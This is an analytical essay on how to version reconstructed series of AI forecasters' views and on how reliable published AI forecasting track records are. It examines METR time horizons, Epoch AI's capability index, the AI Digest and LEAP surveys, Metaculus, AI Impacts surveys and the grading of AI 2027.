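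METR later explained the mistake in detail and charted every model's horizon before and after the correction. But it still calls the corrected series Time Horizon 1.1, so two sets of figures have the same version number. The one line about the change in its update log doesn't give the size of the effect. The January announcement still gives the uncorrected 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. The FAQ on the live page gives GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is almost exactly its value in version 1.0. Even a 20 percent cut to the January figure would leave it at 2 hours 51 minutes. If METR had called the corrected series 1.1.1, readers could tell which figures they were looking at.

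METR was more careful about optional changes. It tried several other reasonable curves, some of which lowered recent horizons by up to 35 percent, a larger effect than the mistake had. The curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the calculation. METR published the horizons from these curves as alternatives and left the main series unchanged. A backcaster who is unsure about a conversion rule can do the same, and change the main series only when the case for a new rule is strong.

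### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model, based on 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Epoch AI makes all these estimates together, so a model's score can shift slightly even if its own data haven't changed. If newer models do unexpectedly badly on a benchmark, Epoch AI's estimate of its difficulty rises, and so does the score of an older model that did well on it.

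Epoch AI set its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. If new evidence suggests that GPT-5 was weaker than people thought, its score stays at 150 and other models' scores change instead. Epoch AI says it may revisit these two reference points, in which case almost every score could change without any new evidence.

A change in the scoring rule could have a larger effect. AIgazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that the index now uses each model's best result across settings, such as different reasoning modes, instead of scoring each setting separately. If that is right, a model tested in ten settings has more chances of a lucky high score than one tested in two.

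Even small revisions can change which model ranks first. When Claude Fable 5 took first place, ProPakistani reported its score as 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. A later re-estimate could reverse that lead without either model changing, so anyone who cites it should record the date.

Epoch AI has made the code for the index public and offers its benchmark data as a download. But its guide to the index, which explains why scores change, doesn't mention an archive of earlier scores. Some old values remain in the tables that accompany its articles, such as the score of 153.99 for Gemini 3 Pro in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A reader who wants the whole index as it stood on a particular day needs a copy that someone saved at the time. Epoch AI already keeps a dated changelog for its database of AI models, so it could probably keep one for the index without much trouble.

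### What to store with each version

Each version of a backcast should have its own number and a short description of how the backcaster made it. For the example of seven forecasters, the descriptions might look like this:

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot date | January 31, 2022 | January 31, 2022 | January 31, 2022 |
| Evidence cutoff | January 31, 2022 | January 31, 2022 | January 31, 2022 |
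| Collection ended | March 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Conversion rule | Same chance every year | Same chance every year | Rising chance |
| Panel | A–G, 5 documented | A–G, 7 documented | A–G, 7 documented |
| Group median | 2045 | 2041 | 2038 |
| Reason for change | – | Found interviews with F and G | Old rule gave dates too late in a test |

The evidence cutoff and the collection date are easy to confuse. The interviews with F and G took place before the cutoff, but the backcaster didn't find them until June 2026. Without a collection date, readers can't tell why version 1.0 left out the interviews.

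The backcaster can number each version of the series, changing the first digit for a new method or panel and the second for new evidence or a correction. Another scheme would work, provided that no two sets of figures have the same number. The backcaster should also save the log of quotes and the position assigned to each one, since a later reader can't check a median without them. If a language model interpreted the quotes, its exact version and instructions are part of the method.

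Errors need a new version too. Suppose the backcaster discovers that the interview with F took place in March 2022, after the cutoff. She should publish version 2.1 without it, add the reason to the log and put a warning on version 2.0. The median of the remaining six forecasters is 2041.5, almost the same as in version 1.1 but for a different reason, which readers could easily miss without the log. Version 2.0 should stay available with its warning, because people may have cited it. A spelling correction that changes no quote, date or number doesn't need a new version.

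A backcaster who controls the archive can rewrite it. Depositing each version with an outside archive on the day of publication makes this much harder. The backcaster can still make only the corrections they like, but the deposited versions preserve evidence of this.

### Joining live readings to a reconstruction

Suppose a backcaster reconstructs the seven forecasters' positions up to September 2026 from public statements, then starts surveying them directly in October. Their median in the first survey is 2035, but public statements alone would have given 2032 for the same month. A line joining the two series would show a three-year jump even though nobody had changed their mind. AI Impacts' comparison of surveys with public statements, described earlier, suggests that gaps of this size are quite likely.

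She can measure the gap by using both methods for a few months, as statistical agencies do when they classify firms both ways during an overlap period. Whoever does the reconstruction shouldn't see the survey answers beforehand. She could then shift the older series three years later to close the gap, but that would assume that public statements had always been three years too early. It is safer to keep the two series separate and report the gap, much as the AI Futures Project presents its models' results separately from its forecasters' own views.

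METR had to join two series when it revised its time horizons, because it hadn't retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks. It used their old estimates in the new trend, gave those points two colors on the chart and called the result "stitched." The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, at about 196 days. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both trends share their earliest points. Readers can see the overlap from the colors on the chart.

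A recalculated past reading also needs a mark. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro* lists the model as 65th of 242 in the ECI now and first of 143 when OpenAI released it in October 2025. Epoch AI may have stored the earlier rank in October 2025, or may have calculated it later by applying today's scores to the models that existed then. The two methods could give different ranks, because today's scores depend on tests that nobody had run in October 2025. If the backcaster reconstructs October 2026 again in 2028, with more interviews, the result should likewise go in the reconstructed series, and the original survey answers should stay unchanged.

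### Do several versions confuse readers?

Most readers want to know what forecasters thought in January 2022, and one answer may help them more than three. Publishing every version with equal prominence would also suggest that they are equally good, even though version 2.0 includes two interviews that version 1.0 lacks. People could cite whichever median suited their argument.

The usual solution is to show one version by default and archive the rest. The St. Louis Fed does this with two websites, FRED for the latest figures and ALFRED for the older vintages, and METR labels version 1.1 "Current." The backcaster should announce in advance a rule for choosing the default, such as always showing the latest version, so that she can't go back to an older one because its result looks better.

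Each version also needs a permanent address, so that a link in an article from April 2026 still leads to the figure the article quoted. If corrections are frequent, the backcaster can publish the small ones together every three months and any serious one right away. The default chart can list each version's result in a single line, such as "2038 in version 2.0; 2041 in version 1.1; 2045 in version 1.0," with a link to the log for readers who remember 2045 and want to know why it changed.

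## What do published AI track records show when held to these rules?

Published track records differ on whether forecasters have expected AI progress to come too slowly or too fast. To judge how far to trust each record, it helps to know whether the forecasts were stored before the outcome, whether the list of questions was fixed beforehand, whether the record includes every forecast, and who graded it.

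Four of the records below come from surveys, panels or platforms. AI Digest, an online publication, had 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI analyzed the results. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of forecasting world events. Metaculus has collected forecasts of AGI for years. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*.

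The other four look back. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, compares their scenario with what happened. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI, scores several groups and himself in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) publicly lists the "loudest" predictions with a verdict on each. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series, grades a sample of public remarks.

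| Record | Stored before the outcome? | Questions fixed beforehand? | All forecasts reported? | Who graded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | Yes | Yes | Group median for every question | The organizers and Epoch AI |
| LEAP | Yes | Yes, in each wave | Group results for every question | Forecasting Research Institute; for AGI, the panel itself |
| Metaculus AGI questions | Yes | Yes | Group forecast over time | Nobody yet |
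| AI Impacts surveys | Yes | Yes | Group medians | Alexander and other judges, afterward |
| AI 2027 | Yes | Partly: the text was public, but the graders chose what to measure | Yes, in a spreadsheet | The forecasters themselves |
| Todd's comparison | Yes | For the panel's questions, but not for public claims | No | One of the forecasters |
| AI Forecast Ledger | Yes, as public remarks | No | No | The site's editors, with two AI models as checkers |
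| *2025 in AI predictions* | Yes, as public remarks | No | No | The author of the series |

All eight rely on forecasts that people made before the outcome. The main difference is who picked the questions, and when.

### One-year forecasts on fixed questions

The AI Digest survey does best on the four questions. It asked 11 questions, and seven of them called for a number:

| Question | Value when people forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
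|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard math problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
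| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey's median forecast was too low on five questions and too high on two, although it was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The respondents were not typical, since most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group still underestimated revenue by almost half.

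Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the outdated number explains roughly 40 percent of the gap. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8 times.

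The other four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' risk in a particular area. OpenAI dropped one of those areas, persuasion, so that question can't be graded. For the remaining three, the median forecaster gave 60 percent for cybersecurity, 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65 percent for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so these forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, and OpenAI controlled the outcomes.

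Even a well-kept record needs dates and versions. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent while the survey was open, and the organizers didn't update their reference figures until several weeks after the launch. Respondents who gave different answers may therefore have seen different evidence. Epoch AI also changed the OSWorld outcome from 66.3 to 72.6 percent after writing its analysis, which raised the median forecast's error from about 6 points to 13.

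LEAP's near-term forecasts have been less accurate than AI Digest's on at least one shared subject, the FrontierMath benchmark. When Todd joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, he predicted a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most panelists' forecasts. Todd reports that the best score was 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents gave a median forecast of 40 percent, even though they had less information and an earlier deadline. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average. The best score had already reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

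The panel was also slow on METR's time horizons, measured this time as the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP asked how long the best horizon would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Anyone who answered in the last three days could have seen that result, so a strict grader would exclude those answers.

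The same panelists forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours, with a median of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo expected METR's horizon to double every four months and Lifland every four and a half. At those rates, a horizon of 3.1 hours in early May would reach eight hours in October or November 2026. The trend could slow, but it would have to slow dramatically to match the experts' median.

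### How views changed between rounds

LEAP is especially useful for studying changes of mind because it asks the same people the same questions more than once. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. A 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and an 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

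Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Neither new members nor faulty memory can explain these changes. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74 percent of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15 percent rose and 11 percent fell by more than a point.

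Metaculus records changes more often, though its history is harder to interpret. Alexander followed its easier AGI question until 2023. The forecast began at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, rose by about 15 years, and then dropped sharply in April 2022, around the time Google described its PaLM language model. ChatGPT and GPT-4 barely changed it. If the 2023 forecast was right, the one from three years earlier was about 25 years too late.

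That record was made at the time, but the forecasts in it may be old. Kokotajlo wrote that he hadn't updated his own forecast on this question for two years before he returned to it in April and May 2022. He thought big news often prompts people to reconsider arguments they could have considered earlier. If a platform keeps counting old forecasts, gradual changes can look sudden, just as they can when a backcaster carries an old statement forward.

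Metaculus also has many AI questions with known answers. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, which compared the site's forecasts with a simple rule based on how often similar events had happened before. Metaculus beat the rule by 0.88 points on AI questions and by 1.25 on all questions. Its advantage on AI questions was therefore about 70 percent as large as its overall advantage, though Alexander describes it as about half. A separate analysis of a tournament with monetary incentives, published by Open Philanthropy, found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. Its author warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

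AI Impacts' surveys cover the longest period. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from a Hungarian business site, reports on the latest round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Each date below is the year by which researchers gave even odds:

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
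| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two milestones sound almost the same, yet their dates in the latest round are 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Quoting just one column can make the surveyed researchers look either impatient or extremely cautious. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, however, so the direction of change doesn't depend on the wording.

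The table doesn't show how individual researchers changed their minds. Only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and from five conferences and a journal in the latest round. In that round, it emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. Some of the 17-year fall in the HLMI date since 2022 could therefore come from a different mix of respondents.

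### Milestones that AI had already reached

The 2016 and 2022 surveys also asked when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. Alexander graded both sets of predictions in 2023. The 2016 researchers did well, with six milestones arriving earlier than their median date and six later. They predicted that AI would write the history essay in 2023, the same year Alexander gives.

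The 2022 researchers did much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than their median date and none arrived later. ChatGPT achieved five milestones three months after the survey closed, though the median forecasts had put them four to ten years away. Alexander suggests that researchers may give a similar number of years for anything that sounds moderately hard, regardless of when someone asks. Over the six years between the surveys, the median milestone date moved three years later, about half the shift expected if researchers had kept giving the same number of years.

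Three of the nine weren't forecasts. The judges decided that the poker program Pluribus had played well enough in 2019 to win the World Series of Poker, but the 2022 median for that milestone was 2027. Alexander also dates two others to 2021: sorting unfamiliar objects into classes and writing simple sorting programs in Python. The 2022 median for both was 2025. A few respondents noticed that AI had already reached a milestone and answered zero years. The others may not have known, may have set a higher standard, or may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something that had already happened. These three answers reflect what researchers knew or how they read the question, so a grader should list them separately from the forecasts.

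Alexander grades two milestones inconsistently. His table for the 2016 survey counts building a three-dimensional model from a video as met in 2021, and transcribing speech as well as a human as met in 2022. His table for the 2022 survey marks both as not yet met. They are among the six milestones he counts as early for the 2016 group. If AI hadn't met them, that group's balance changes from six early and six late to four early and six late. If it had, the 2022 group was too slow on 11 milestones rather than nine. The 2022 group was clearly too slow in either case, but the 2016 group's apparent lack of bias depends on these two doubtful verdicts.

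### How fast is AI 2027 coming true?

AI 2027 described particular events and numbers month by month, so its authors could later measure how fast reality was following it. They call their measure the pace of progress. A pace of 1 means that reality matches the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. In its simplest form,

Pace = time the scenario allowed for a change / time the change took

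OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. The leading company in the scenario reached $500 billion in June, two months later, but OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months. On this simple measure, the pace for that prediction is 2/6, or about 0.33.

The AI Futures Project calculated a pace for each of 15 predictions about 2025 and concluded that actual progress was roughly 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. That figure weights each category of prediction equally. The plain average of the 15 predictions (75 percent) and their median (84 percent) are higher because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The forecasters reasonably argue that computing power is less informative than what AI can do with it, and they published both results. But they chose the weights after the events, so the result is better read as a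 range of 65 to 84 percent.

A category score can also hide opposite results. According to a reply from the forecasters' side on the blog Second Thoughts, the 80 percent score for business results averages revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with valuation, which was behind it.

Graders need the original version of a forecast. For example, METR's 80 percent time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the speed of a central run of the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the speed of the curve they published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the published curve, so 0.66 is the fair grade for the forecast. The 1.04 figure still helps in judging whether the underlying model was sound.

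The other case concerns uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the development of AI software. After AI 2027 appeared, METR published an experiment in which programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, and its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. As an invented example, suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 20 to 50 percent, and the forecasters later decide that it rose from 5 to 25 percent. Uplift rose by 5 of the expected 30 points if measured from the old starting point, a pace of 17 percent, but by 20 of 30 if measured from the corrected one, a pace of 67 percent. The actual grading also gave uplift a score of 17 percent, which the reply on Second Thoughts attributes mostly to the lowered estimate.

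The forecasters then use the overall pace to adjust the scenario's later dates. In AI 2027, the automation of coding leads to superintelligence over the course of 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32, so this period would start in December 2027 and end in mid-2029. At 84 percent, it would start in May 2027. When the forecasters also allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, their own estimate moves to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

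Todd later put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, citing the update in which the AI Futures Project added estimates of uplift and revenue to its timelines model. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from the fall of 2025, found that events were only about a month behind the scenario. This is closer to the other estimates than it sounds, because a one-month delay after six months means a pace of 83 percent, and a pace of 65 percent would mean a delay of two months.

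Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded the qualitative predictions and found most of them on pace, though these verdicts are harder to check. Both admit that one prediction was easy because it described how companies already trained AI models. They also list as a failure their prediction that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead, and now think the lead is two months at most.

### Picking predictions after the outcome

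Track records based on well-known remarks look very different. As of September 4, 2026, AI Forecast Ledger listed 11 predictions, five of which had verdicts. Only one of those five had come true, a bet by Yudkowsky that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four, from Hinton, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, had all predicted faster progress than occurred.

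The site keeps archived sources and a dated history of each verdict. But it began adding these predictions in June 2026, after the deadlines of all five that have been settled, so the editors could have known how those five had turned out when they chose them.

These track records also use tests written after the fact. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists." AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023. Headcount is a good test of his advice about training, but it doesn't settle his prediction, which was that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists by 2021. Two AI models agreed with the verdict, but their agreement shows only that the evidence fits the site's test.

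*2025 in AI predictions* has a similar result. Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that it grades, nine overestimated AI and one underestimated it. Another was partly right, and the only fully correct one came from the skeptic Gary Marcus. The author points out that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to make striking near-term predictions.

The date of grading adds another bias. Suppose five people predict that AI will reach a milestone in 2025, 2026, 2028, 2032 and 2040, and it arrives in 2028. At the start of 2027, a ledger shows two misses, both too early, and three open predictions. No prediction can be graded as too late until the milestone arrives. By the end of 2028, the same ledger shows two predictions that were too early, one that was right and two that were too late. Many of the open predictions on AI Forecast Ledger have deadlines of 2029 or later, so its 20 percent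 success rate covers only the forecasts with the earliest deadlines.

Todd's comparison has the opposite bias. Most of the forecasts he grades are for the end of 2026, but he published on October 24. A benchmark's best score can rise but not fall, so by October a forecast could already have proved too low, but none could be confirmed as too high until December. His predictions for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro had clearly failed. His forecasts of a six-hour METR horizon and $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies were still open, although he counts both as within his range. He says the revenue forecast may prove too optimistic.

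### Too slow or too fast?

The choice of predictions explains much of the disagreement. Many bold claims that people volunteer about the next year turn out wrong, but when organizers ask everyone the same questions, the typical answer is about right or too low. AI Digest's respondents also mostly expected rapid progress, but they didn't show the overconfidence of the public remarks.

The kind of question also matters. AI Digest asked for benchmark scores and revenue, while many of the failed public claims were about AI replacing workers or surpassing every human. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. A forecaster could therefore underestimate progress on benchmark scores and still expect effects on work too soon. Revenue is an exception, because it grew faster than almost everyone expected and faster than AI 2027 predicted.

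A few findings hold up when we count only answers given at the time to fixed questions. AI researchers in 2022 expected much slower progress in language models than occurred. LEAP's panelists underestimated how fast AI would improve on math and programming benchmarks, and AI Digest's respondents underestimated how fast revenue would grow. LEAP's experts and superforecasters have also raised their expectations of AI's impact since 2025.

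Todd's ranking of the groups is less secure. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts did better, and that company leaders were mostly only a little too optimistic. But leaders' best-known forecasts are remarks they chose to make in public. Todd also suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months, and a rule like that, chosen after the fact, makes any group look better. For example, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger and *2025 in AI predictions* both grade that as a miss, but under Todd's rule it would not count as a miss if it came true within 18 months.

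Other evidence casts doubt on the ranking of experts and superforecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a 169-person tournament on existential risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, only some of which concerned AI. In LEAP's latest round, superforecasters expected faster progress on METR's time horizon than experts did.

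Mathematics may soon provide a sharper test. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least an 81 percent chance of this by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 percent or less. OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026, but mathematicians may need years to confirm it. If they confirm it, an expert who said 81 percent will have a Brier score of 0.04 and one who said 30 percent will have 0.49. Todd gave 7 percent by the end of 2027, which would score 0.86. He admits that this estimate was far off, but leaves it out when he counts two misses among his five forecasts.

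### What short-range accuracy shows about AGI

Accurate forecasts of next year's benchmarks are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. AI Digest's respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others. Those with longer timelines were slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

One reason is that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose AGI median was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ mainly over how much benchmark progress means for the wider economy. Suppose a reader thinks each view is equally likely to be right. The short-timeline view gives a 60 percent chance that a benchmark score will pass 40 percent within a year, and the long-timeline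 view gives 50 percent. If the score passes 40 percent, the reader's confidence in the short-timeline view should rise to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55

The result is evidence, but it raises the reader's confidence by only five percentage points. A question on which the two views gave 80 and 20 percent would raise it to 80 percent.

Individual records support the same conclusion. Many people now think Cotra's 2020 forecast put transformative AI too late, but she came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey. She had revised her timelines by then, so her survey result isn't evidence for or against the 2020 forecast.

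The 2022 tournament included both kinds of question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave even odds of advanced AI by 2060 and a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. One aim of the tournament was to see whether accurate short-term forecasters held different long-term views. But only 38 of its 172 questions have known outcomes so far, all of them short-term, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Accuracy on energy or bioweapons questions may also be a poor guide to someone's judgment of AI.

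In LEAP's latest AGI forecast, the experts' median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, someone with exactly these views would put even odds on AGI arriving by about 2057. That is when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8), if it rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. The outcome also depends on whether most panelists eventually agree that AGI exists, so the panel will judge its own forecast.

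The panel's slow forecasts for METR's horizon are a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, since the same people made both, but they aren't enough to replace it with another date. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Panelists could therefore be wrong about coding and still be right that some other occupation will take decades. Forecasts of how much work AI does in particular occupations would test that directly, and LEAP has begun to collect similar forecasts. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7 percent.
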